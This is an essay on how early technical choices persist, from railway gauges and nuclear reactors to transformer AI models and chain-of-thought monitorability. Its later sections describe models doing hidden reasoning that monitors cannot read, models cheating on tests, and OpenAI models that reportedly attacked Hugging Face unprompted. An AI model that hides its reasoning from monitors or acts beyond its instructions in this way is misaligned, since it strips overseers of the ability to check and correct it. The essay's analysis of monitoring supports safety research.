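The most common distance between railway rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, England. George Stephenson had worked with that gauge at a group of mines and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for other lines. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge but don't think the gain would justify converting.

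Having several railway track gauges cost much more than having a single, slightly narrow one. Early builders mostly wanted to serve their own regions and didn't foresee how much long-distance traffic there would be. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in widespread use. Where two gauges met, workers had to move freight to other wagons or change the wheels.

Most railways in the US South used a gauge of 5 feet. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, they converted about 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to standard gauge for trains to run on both. Crews had removed many of the spikes beforehand, so on most of the track they only had to move one rail three inches inwards. The railways could agree on a date partly because they already belonged to a cartel that set freight rates. The economist Daniel Gross found that the conversion drew traffic from steamships to railways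 but didn't lower prices or noticeably increase total shipments, so the cartel's members kept much of the benefit.

Britain took longer to settle on one gauge. The Great Western Railway opened in 1838 with rails just over 7 feet apart. A government commission found in the 1840s that the company's trains performed better in speed trials, but recommended the narrower gauge because far more track already used it. Parliament restricted new broad-gauge lines in 1846 without making the company convert its existing ones. The company added a third rail on some routes so both kinds of train could use them, and gradually converted the rest. Several thousand workers finished the conversion over a weekend in May 1892, 54 years after the line had opened.

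These conversions show that people can undo lock-in by acting together. However, both narrowed the track, which is easier than widening it because the sleepers are already long enough. The cost also grows with the network. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways, a cost that has so far prevented the change. He adds that every region that has settled on a single gauge has settled on one of the earliest, so coordination has removed much of the incompatibility but not the influence of early choices.

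British coal wagons, another of Puffert's cases, are better evidence of a costly mistake. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked their small size in 1915. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons and the equipment to handle them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But coal mines owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons had changed. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the mines and the railways in the 1940s. Puffert thinks this may count as an error people could have fixed earlier, though Scott didn't work out whether changing the law and ownership would have cost more than it saved.

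### Light-water nuclear reactors

In nuclear power, the choice of design affected the risk of serious accidents as well as cost. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Some rival designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and others use gas as the coolant and graphite as the moderator.

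In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Robin Cowan argued that light-water reactors came to dominate the market largely because the US Navy had adopted them early for submarines and developed them heavily. During the Cold War, the US government also wanted to show quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted a ship's reactor for the country's first civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the plant was running less than four years after work began. Milton Shaw, who led the project, took charge of the government's reactor development in 1964 and brought the navy's experience into civilian policy.

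Cowan argued that light water then kept its lead because engineers had learned so much from building it. This could keep out a better design. Suppose, for illustration, that the first plant of either type costs $10 billion. The price of a light-water plant falls by 10% each time the number built doubles, so after 64 plants it is about $5.3 billion. The rival's price would fall by 20% with each doubling, and its eighth plant would be cheaper than a light-water plant. But the first seven would cost about $11 billion more in total than seven light-water plants. A power company that wants one plant has no reason to pay part of that extra cost, although later buyers would benefit.

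The real learning effect is harder to measure, and construction costs in some countries rose as companies built more plants. Better evidence of learning comes from how well plants run. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) shows that reactors' average output, as a share of their maximum, has increased in every decade since the 1970s and reached 83.7% in 2025. That figure covers all reactor types, but most reactors are light-water.

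Britain and France both started with gas-cooled reactors, so their early experience favoured that design over light water. But France switched to light water around 1970, and Britain chose it for Sizewell B in the 1980s. This suggests that a large international lead can outweigh a local one. Light water might also simply have been the better choice by then, since buyers would see the same low price either way.

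Light-water reactors still have a large lead. They make up 353 of the 417 operating reactors in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* and provide about 90% of the capacity. They also account for eight of the ten most recent construction starts in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*.

#### Whether the rivals were safer

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel can melt, as it did in light-water reactors at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Pebble-bed reactors, which are cooled by gas, are designed to prevent this. Their fuel comes in graphite balls about the size of a tennis ball, each containing thousands of tiny particles coated in several protective layers. The core produces much less heat for its volume than a light-water core, so the heat can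 escape without pumps.

In 2023 Chinese researchers tested whether reactors could cool without power at Shidaowan, the first commercial pebble-bed plant of its kind. They ran each of the plant's two reactors at 200 megawatts of heat, then cut power to the pumps and blowers. Both shut down and cooled without any active cooling system. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, calls this the first confirmation that an inherently safe reactor can exist at commercial scale. Japanese researchers went further at a smaller gas-cooled test reactor. JAEA, the country's atomic energy agency, reports that it stabilised even without control rods.

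The German safety organisation GRS accepts that the pebble bed design should make a meltdown physically impossible, but objects to calling the whole plant inherently safe. GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* explains that air or water could get into the core and damage the graphite. Water is a particular concern because the steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the reactor, so a leak would push water into the reactor. The plant also lacks the pressure-tight containment building that light-water plants normally have, and relies mainly on the coatings around the fuel to hold in radioactive material.

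Some rivals to the light-water reactor were clearly worse. The Chernobyl reactor, which used graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant, could become more reactive when the water boiled. If countries had avoided light-water reactors, they would not necessarily have chosen pebble-bed reactors instead.

#### Whether the rivals were cheaper

*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) makes the strongest claim for lock-in, that light-water reactors blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical". The claim that those designs were more economical is especially doubtful. Germany's commercial pebble-bed plant closed in 1989 for technical, safety and economic reasons, after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power. China's pebble-bed plant took about eleven years to build. A core that produces less heat for its volume is easier to cool, but it is also harder to get a lot of electricity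 from one such reactor.

Cost forecasts for new designs are disputed too. The Cato Institute (2025) expects the current revival of nuclear power, including the newer designs, to fail as the previous one did. Light-water reactors aren't reliably cheap either. According to the Breakthrough Journal, the only completed examples of the AP1000, a modern light-water design, are in China and at Vogtle in Georgia, which has two, and Western builders are unlikely to match the Chinese costs.

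Critics of light-water reactors can reply that rival designs never had the same chance to improve. This is Cowan's main point, and he gives engineering reasons to think that some of them would have been better with equal development. But we can't observe the costs of plants that were never built. Engineers in the 1950s didn't have the data to compare the designs either, so the clearest mistake was to narrow the search so early, whichever design would have turned out best.

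#### Leaving light water

Regulation can make it harder to switch reactor designs. GRS notes that some existing requirements, including those on core meltdown, don't apply directly to gas-cooled reactors, so regulators have to develop new ones. An inspector trained on one design may also not know what to look for in another.

Even so, the early choice hasn't kept the alternatives out permanently. In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of four gas-cooled pebble-bed reactors at a chemical plant in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that this was the first US permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The developers expect to need an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 10 miles (16 km) for an ordinary plant. But Dow, which owns the site, hasn't decided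 whether to build the reactors, and they would also need an operating licence. China is further ahead, and workers there poured the first concrete for a larger gas-cooled plant in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026).

Light water also benefits from the new interest in small reactors. In September 2026 US regulators issued the country's first construction permit for the BWRX-300, a small light-water reactor, at a site in Tennessee (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*). An established design can keep its lead by adopting some of its rivals' advantages, in this case smaller size.

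Engineers managed light-water reactors by adding protection around them, and AI developers might be able to do the same with a system they can't fully inspect. But a reactor stays in one place, whereas a company can copy an AI model in minutes.

### Internet protocols without authentication

The early internet connected a fairly small group of researchers who mostly trusted one another. Its designers wanted messages to get through, and several of the main protocols had no built-in way to check that people were who they claimed to be. The 1982 standard for sending email let senders write any return address. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks have used since 1989 to announce which addresses they can reach, accepted those announcements without verifying them. The first version of the web, soon afterwards, gave users no reliable way to check that they had reached the right site.

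Researchers already knew some of the mathematics needed to do better. Public-key cryptography, which lets people verify a digital signature without sharing a secret in advance, dates from the 1970s. But computers were slow, patents and US export controls restricted its use, and strict checks might have held back adoption. So it's hard to call the original decision a plain mistake, although it did far more harm once billions of strangers joined.

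The most successful repair has been the web's move to HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to show that the user has reached the named site. HTTPS appeared in the mid-1990s, but most sites outside banking and shopping went without it for years. In 2015 Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, and browsers started labelling unprotected sites as "not secure". Google's Chrome team reported in 2025 that the share of page loads using HTTPS had risen from roughly 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020, and had changed little since. A site could switch without waiting for others, and a few browser makers could put pressure on nearly all sites.

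Email was harder because the receiver has to decide what to do with messages that fail a check. Engineers developed ways to confirm that a message came from the domain in its address, but many senders never set them up. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring them from bulk senders. Google said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year. Fraud continues because a criminal can register a lookalike domain and authenticate mail sent from it.

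Routing remains the weakest of the three. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally told other networks to send it YouTube's traffic, which took the site offline in much of the world for about two hours. Networks can now publish signed records of which addresses belong to them, so others can reject false claims. By May 2024 these records covered more than half of the routes for the older and still common type of internet address.

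A signed record confirms where an internet route should end, but doesn't prove that the path there is genuine. A standard for checking the whole path has existed since 2017, though hardly anyone uses it because it works fully only if every network on the path takes part. If half of all networks adopted it at random and a typical path crossed four of them, only one path in 16 would be fully protected, so early adopters would get very little in return for the expense.

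All three fixes added a check to a system that people were already using, and their success depended mainly on who had to act. Engineers now have to make another such change, to quantum-resistant cryptography.

### How far the cases support lock-in

| Case | What came first | Was a better option known? | Cost of switching | How long the early choice lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
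| Keyboards | QWERTY, 1870s | Disputed, and the gain was probably small | About 100 hours of retraining | Over 150 years | It hasn't |
| Home video | Betamax, 1975 | Yes, for longer recordings | A new recorder and tapes | About 10 years | VHS won, and DVDs later replaced it |
| Railway gauge | Stephenson's gauge, then regional variants | Yes, a shared gauge | Converting track and wheels together | 54 years on the Great Western | Railways converted, though some countries still have several gauges |
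| Nuclear reactors | Light water, 1950s | Disputed | Several expensive early plants and new rules | About 70 years | It hasn't, though rivals are under construction |
| Internet protocols | Versions without authentication, 1980s and early 1990s | Partly | Low for websites, high for routing | About 25 years for the web | HTTPS fixed most of the web, but email and routing remain incomplete |

Early choices of technical standards often last for decades but rarely prove permanent, though we can't learn much from 150 years of history about the millions of years that worry some writers on AI. The evidence is weakest for cases where people kept a standard they knew was a clear mistake and could have replaced at a reasonable cost. British coal wagons are a good candidate, but economists dispute the more famous examples of the QWERTY keyboard and light-water nuclear reactors.

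The choice of cases also makes lock-in look more common than it is. Economists write about QWERTY because it has lasted so long and seems odd, and they have less reason to write about the many early standards that disappeared within a few years. David himself called keyboards and railway gauges "heuristically useful rather than proto-typical", and thought that real systems usually face disruption more often.

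The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because people notice a bad standard when they can compare it with something better, such as Dvorak's keyboard or a wider railway gauge. If an early success stopped anyone from developing the better option, the loss may go unrecorded. A fairer study would list all the standards that competed in a given period before looking at which ones survived, and then follow each of them. It would still leave out any mistake so serious that nobody was left to record it.

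AI also differs from these technologies in ways that affect how long an early choice might last. Switching should be easier because companies replace AI models far more often than power stations, and because AI can help rewrite the software that ties a business to its current system. But an AI system, unlike a keyboard, might influence the people deciding whether to replace it. There could also be less time to switch. Most websites took about 25 years to get authentication, and the fraud in the meantime was tolerable, but 25 years of highly capable agents that nobody can check might not be.

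Most of these contests were between products that did the same job, so buyers had to choose one. A company can have both autonomy and interpretability, because they do different jobs. The closest parallel is therefore the internet, where a useful capability spread first and people added ways to check it later. If an inspection tool works on models that companies already use, each company could adopt it alone, as websites did with HTTPS. If it works only on a new kind of model, developers would face something more like the switch from light-water reactors, and would have to pay for several inferior versions before the new design caught up.

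## How far AI's design has depended on early choices

How much developers would lose by switching to AI models that are easier to inspect depends on why they build models the way they do now. If current designs became standard by luck, a different one might do just as well after a few years of work. If competition would have led to the current designs anyway, a developer that chose differently would stay at a disadvantage.

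### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if it is no better than the alternatives. An idea that suits existing chips is easier to test, so more researchers work on it. Chip makers then design for whatever most researchers use, which makes rival ideas even harder to test. This works like Arthur's model of increasing returns, with researchers as the adopters.

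Hooker's main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had a good way to train these networks and had built some that could read handwritten digits. But training takes a huge number of simple multiplications, and ordinary processors did only a few at a time. Graphics processors can do thousands at once because video games have to colour millions of pixels for every frame.

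In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford used graphics processors to train one type of neural network up to 70 times as fast. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues in Toronto trained a network on two gaming graphics cards and won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. That same year, Google used 1,000 ordinary machines to train a network with a billion connections. In 2013 a Stanford team trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics processors.

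People who bought video games paid for much of the development of the chips that made neural networks practical. Without those chips, neural networks might have taken years longer to become practical, but they probably still would have, because processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s and chip makers had to design chips that did more calculations in parallel anyway.

Graphics processors also sped up methods that competed with neural networks. Support vector machines, a leading rival in the 2000s, sort data by finding the best boundary between categories. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues used a graphics processor to train them 9 to 35 times as fast. Neural networks still overtook them, which suggests that the hardware affected when this happened more than whether it did.

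Hooker's argument is stronger for ideas that were never properly tested. *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google, describes one such idea, capsule networks, which are meant to keep track of how an object's parts fit together. Their basic operations didn't match the ones that existing chips and software handled well, so experiments ran slowly, and few people could run enough of them to find out whether the design was a dead end.

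### The transformer

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all leading AI models. Before it, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, so a 1,000-word passage took 1,000 consecutive steps. During training, a transformer processes all the words in a passage at the same time, one layer after another. A transformer with 100 layers needs about 100 consecutive steps, however long the passage is. Graphics processors are very good at this kind of parallel work.

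Chip makers have since adapted to the transformer, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. In 2022 Nvidia announced a processor with circuitry called the Transformer Engine, and in 2024 a start-up called Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers.

Estimates of how much progress the transformer accounts for vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it was worth between 3 and 46 times as much computing power, or nearly two years of the field's usual progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed much more to it. They tried to account for the gain in efficiency from better methods between 2012 and 2023, which Ho's team had estimated at about 22,000-fold. Their tests of the main innovations on small models explained less than a hundredfold gain. They could explain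 a gain of nearly 7,000-fold only by including effects that grow with scale, and most of that came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers.

The transformer's advantage therefore depends on how much computing power people use. Suppose it is a factor of 2 in a small experiment and doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After a millionfold increase, it is a factor of 128. A researcher who compared the two designs in 2017 would have seen only a small part of the eventual difference.

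Whether the transformer won by luck depends on how soon another design would have done the same job, not on how much the transformer contributed. By 2025 some other designs were close rivals. Maximilian Beck and colleagues found in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) that a modernised recurrent network compared well with transformers in models of up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), especially on long texts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built a hybrid called Kimi Linear. For every layer of ordinary attention, the operation that lets each word draw on the others, it has three layers that need less computation. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear outperformed a comparable model that used only ordinary attention, and generated text up to six times as fast when the input was very long.

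Another Chinese company, MiniMax, instead returned to full attention for its M2 model in 2025, after using a form that needs less computation in M1 earlier that year. Its engineers said that the form used in M1 did worse on problems with many reasoning steps and had less mature software. The first reason suggests that the transformer is better, and the second is an example of Hooker's lottery.

These rivals came years after the transformer, and their designers learned from it, so they are weak evidence about what would have happened without it. But attention dates from 2014, and researchers had strong reasons to want a design that trained quickly on parallel chips. If a comparable design would otherwise have arrived in 2022, five years after the transformer, and this family of designs leads until 2037, the transformer's contingency on MacAskill and colleagues' formula is 5/20, or a quarter.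 This estimate is a guess, but one close to 1 would be hard to defend.

### Why models of human text came before agents

In the 2010s it wasn't obvious that the first very capable AI would learn from human writing. Much of the most impressive work used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and developers reward it for success. DeepMind's programs learned Atari games and then beat the best human Go players. In 2019 OpenAI's system beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. These systems didn't explain themselves in words and couldn't follow written instructions.

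Chance arguably decided the order in which AI capabilities arrived. Two of the best-funded laboratories had put much of their effort into game-playing agents. The text that language models needed was available only because billions of people had put their writing online for other reasons and nobody stopped companies from copying it. The transformer came out of work on translation. With stricter copyright enforcement or better simulated worlds, agents might have advanced further before language models caught up.

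The first argument that AI's design did not depend on chance is that a program can learn more from text than from the result of a game. A 1,000-move game that ends in a win or a loss provides at most one bit of information about how well the program played. A model that predicts each word of a 1,000-word text can be corrected 1,000 times.

Trial and error is also hard to start from scratch. Suppose a task on a website takes ten correct clicks in a row, and each page has 20 buttons. A program that clicks at random succeeds once in about 10 trillion attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. A model trained on enough text to choose the right button 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts, and trial and error can then improve it.

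In 2016, OpenAI started Universe, a project to train agents to use a computer's keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on agents of this kind at OpenAI, said in 2025 that the effort came far too early because the agents lacked what a language model learns from text. Companies now build computer-using agents on top of language models. DeepMind, whose researchers believed in learning by trial and error more than almost anyone, also moved to language models. Competition is a better explanation than luck for why developers with such different strategies adopted the same approach.

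The order matters for safety because a model trained on human writing already has human concepts. A user can tell it not to delete files, and it has some idea of what the user would count as deleting a file. It also tends to reason in ordinary language. A powerful agent trained only by trial and error might have lacked both, and people would have had to find a way to communicate with it when it was already dangerous.

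Learning from human writing also had drawbacks. The writing contains plenty of lies and manipulation, and learning from it may have brought capable agents sooner. The advantage may not last, since developers now do much more reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in the field, predicted that agents would learn mostly from their own experience and could find better ways to think than human language.

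### How models came to write out their reasoning

The chain of thought began as a way to get better answers, and readable reasoning was a by-product. In 2022 Google researchers gave a large model worked examples so that it would write out its steps before answering, and its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%. Developers then trained models to reason at length. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results to convince him this would scale came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow.

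Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text a model writes while reasoning to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. A model can get only so far in a single step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there.

A transformer needs written notes for long reasoning because of how it is built. Each time it produces a word, or part of one, information passes through its layers from first to last, and it can return from a late layer to an early one only through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that any long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point.

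Hooker's lottery had the lucky side effect of favoring models that have to write down their work to carry out a long series of steps. Older recurrent networks passed a hidden memory from one word to the next, so in principle they could carry out such a series without writing anything down. The transformer's designers gave up that memory so that training would run well on parallel chips. Some newer rivals, such as the Mamba family, don't fully restore it. William Merrill and colleagues showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that they face much the same limit on consecutive steps as transformers do.

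Korbak and colleagues called the readable chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity". They gave two reasons why it might reveal bad behaviour. A model has to write out some of its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier tasks even when it doesn't have to. The first reason is more reliable, because a model could stop writing out reasoning it doesn't need and still have to do so on hard tasks. Planning a complicated cyberattack would probably take long reasoning, but some harmful actions take very little.

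Training had also left the reasoning text fairly honest. Developers mostly rewarded the final answer and not the reasoning behind it, so training put little pressure on models to make their reasoning look good. Models that cheated on a test sometimes wrote beforehand that they would. One AI system now commonly reads another's reasoning and actions and flags anything suspicious, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions.

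In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The models' reasoning text helped investigators work out what had happened, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) that reading it was one of the only ways to do so.

Korbak and colleagues described several ways to lose this advantage. With more reinforcement learning, the text might drift away from ordinary English, because nothing in the reward requires it to be readable. Rewarding the written reasoning for being short or inoffensive may make it reflect the model's real reasoning less well. Training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning indirectly, since the same network writes both. New architectures might let models reason without writing anything.

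They recommended that developers test for monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They didn't recommend showing the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company worried about embarrassing text might train the model to write more presentable reasoning.

### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth, one of the architectural changes that Korbak and colleagues had in mind, means running some of a model's layers several times so that it does more computation on each word. Adding layers has a similar effect, but it takes more memory and costs more.

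Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025), whose work Korbak and colleagues cite, built a small model that works as follows.

1. Two opening layers turn the text into lists of numbers.
2. Four middle layers process those numbers.
3. The result goes back into the same four layers, together with the original input, as many times as the user chooses.
4. Two closing layers turn the final result into the next word.

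The model stores only eight layers, but with 32 passes through the middle four, each word goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers' worth of computation. The model produces no text between passes, so a reader sees one new word whether it looped twice or 32 times.

Looping can save money on hard questions, since a smaller model can do the work of a larger one. It also reduces how much the model needs to write. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 consecutive steps and a model can do 100 before each word. It needs ten turns, with at least nine notes between them. If looping lets it do 500 steps before each word, it needs only two turns and one note.

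A model with a fixed number of loops can do only so much reasoning internally, so it still needs written reasoning for hard enough problems. Researchers call the more extreme case, in which a model does most of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, "neuralese".

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. According to Hashim, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

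Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny using recurrence. He accepted that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on architectural changes. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional.

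If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from neuralese, and the most alarmed early reactions were overstated. GPT-4 could do little in one step, and a model that can do twice as much still has to write out long reasoning. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so it was asking outsiders to trust a ratio without seeing either number.

Kahn reported that several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that once a leading company had used the technique, others would copy it and go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. This is an argument about path dependence. Everyone can tell when a company has broken a simple rule of "no hidden loops", but a rule of "not too many" requires companies to agree on a number, and each of them can save money by going slightly over it.

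OpenAI could answer that its limited use of loops shows restraint is possible, since it stopped after taking some of the savings. But OpenAI set that limit itself and could raise it if a competitor found that more loops worked better. The critics' prediction is testable. If the leading models of 2028 are about as deep as Astra, the precedent will have done little harm.

Both sides agreed that monitoring was valuable. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic of the reported change, had all co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak. The paper advised developers who adopt an architecture without readable reasoning to explain that decision when they release the model. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office.

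### What makes models harder to monitor

In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which bears on Pachocki's claim. The study used two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The other is controllability, or how far a model can shape its reasoning text on request, for example by writing it all in lower case. If either measure rises, a monitor can rely less on the text.

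The study found that different parts of development affect different measures. The last column below is an inference from how developers use each of them, not one of the study's findings.

| Part of development | What it can increase | What a developer would lose by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Ability to solve problems without written reasoning | Much of the gain in general capability |
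| Some changes of architecture | Ability to solve problems without written reasoning | Some speed or cost savings |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over the reasoning text | Unclear, because the effect varies with the training |
| Training on text written by models | Control over the reasoning text | A cheap source of training data |

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. draganover collected further evidence for this in a December 2026 post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

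A model that has learned more from its training data can skip more steps, just as someone who has memorised the times tables doesn't need to write out 7 × 8. This is probably the hardest effect to avoid, because every developer wants lower perplexity and can get it without changing the architecture. So Pachocki was right that monitoring would get harder even without recurrent depth. But his study found that some architectural changes have the same kind of effect, so the critics had reason to object to adding another one. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming causes that all its competitors share.

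The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before release and has been using those tests to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

The effect of reinforcement learning on models' control over their reasoning text is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models, and none followed instructions about their reasoning text more than 15.4% of the time. In one open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Eight months later, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, so the trend that looked reassuring in March did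 not reliably predict later results.

The choice of training data seems to explain part of the variation. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning. They scored them by multiplying the share of problem cases that a monitor caught by the share of harmless cases that it correctly passed, so a monitor that caught 80% and passed 90% would score 0.72. When they trained on a mixture of subjects, the score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. When they used only maths, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04.

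Extra training on following instructions improved monitorability even when it came last. It raised the best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other. Models that got better at their tasks didn't reliably become easier to monitor. These models were small, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the largest ones, but developers can influence monitorability without giving up reinforcement learning.

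### Training models to be easier to monitor

If training can damage monitorability, it might also repair it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning text helps to predict its output. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought and outputs. The reward for each pair is

r = (1/length) × [log P(output given its own reasoning) − log (average P(output given each of the reasonings))]

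Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, and a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that produced it but 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning wouldn't help a reader predict the answer. The method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one.

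The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. For the first test, they had trained a model to reason more briefly, which saves money but leaves out steps. Another AI model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On one set of science questions, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training raised it to about 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss.

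The paper's summary overstates these results when it says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across the three models. The second test, on a small coding model that earlier training had made very hard to monitor, was more impressive in one way. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the cheating.

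The method also improved models that nobody had damaged first. That is encouraging, but the experiments dealt mostly with text that left out information or misled the reader. A model that no longer needs to write anything to solve a problem is harder to fix. Training could make it write an explanation, but the explanation might not describe how it reached the answer.

Developers have other options if they accept the trade-offs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes moving in the opposite direction from recurrent depth by training a model to stop its internal computation early on easy words, so that more of its reasoning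 has to appear in the text.

### Measuring hidden reasoning

Statements like "within a factor of two" would be more useful if everyone measured the same thing. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind have proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest series of computing steps a model can run without passing through something people can read, such as its written reasoning. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released software that does the same for other networks.

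The following simplified example counts one layer as one step. The problem takes 10,000 consecutive steps, and each model has 100 layers.

| Design | Steps before the model must write | Fewest written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer runs once | 100 | 99 |
| 40 of the layers run 3 times | 180 | 55 |
| 40 of the layers run 32 times | 1,340 | 7 |
| Hidden results carry over from word to word | No fixed limit | 0 |

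The second design is within a factor of two of the first, which is how Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4. It needs barely half as many notes, but a monitor would still have plenty to read. In the last design, full neuralese, the hidden reasoning can go on for as long as the model runs.

Developers can calculate this measure from a design before they spend anything on training. It also reveals little about how the model works, so companies would have less reason to keep it secret than most technical details. A regulator or a group of companies could set a limit and ask each developer to report its figure, though someone would have to verify it.

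The measure has a serious gap because it shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much a model does. Two models with the same depth can do very different amounts of hidden reasoning if one had better pretraining. A limit on depth would therefore stop companies from moving to neuralese but wouldn't prevent the decline that Pachocki attributes to other causes. draganover proposes that all leading developers publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI already has. With this information and a model's depth, outsiders could tell whether its hidden ability came from its design or its training.

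Disclosure doesn't make anyone accept a less capable model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. That is easy when the gain is slight, but companies would find it much harder to turn down a change that halved their costs.

### Luck and competition

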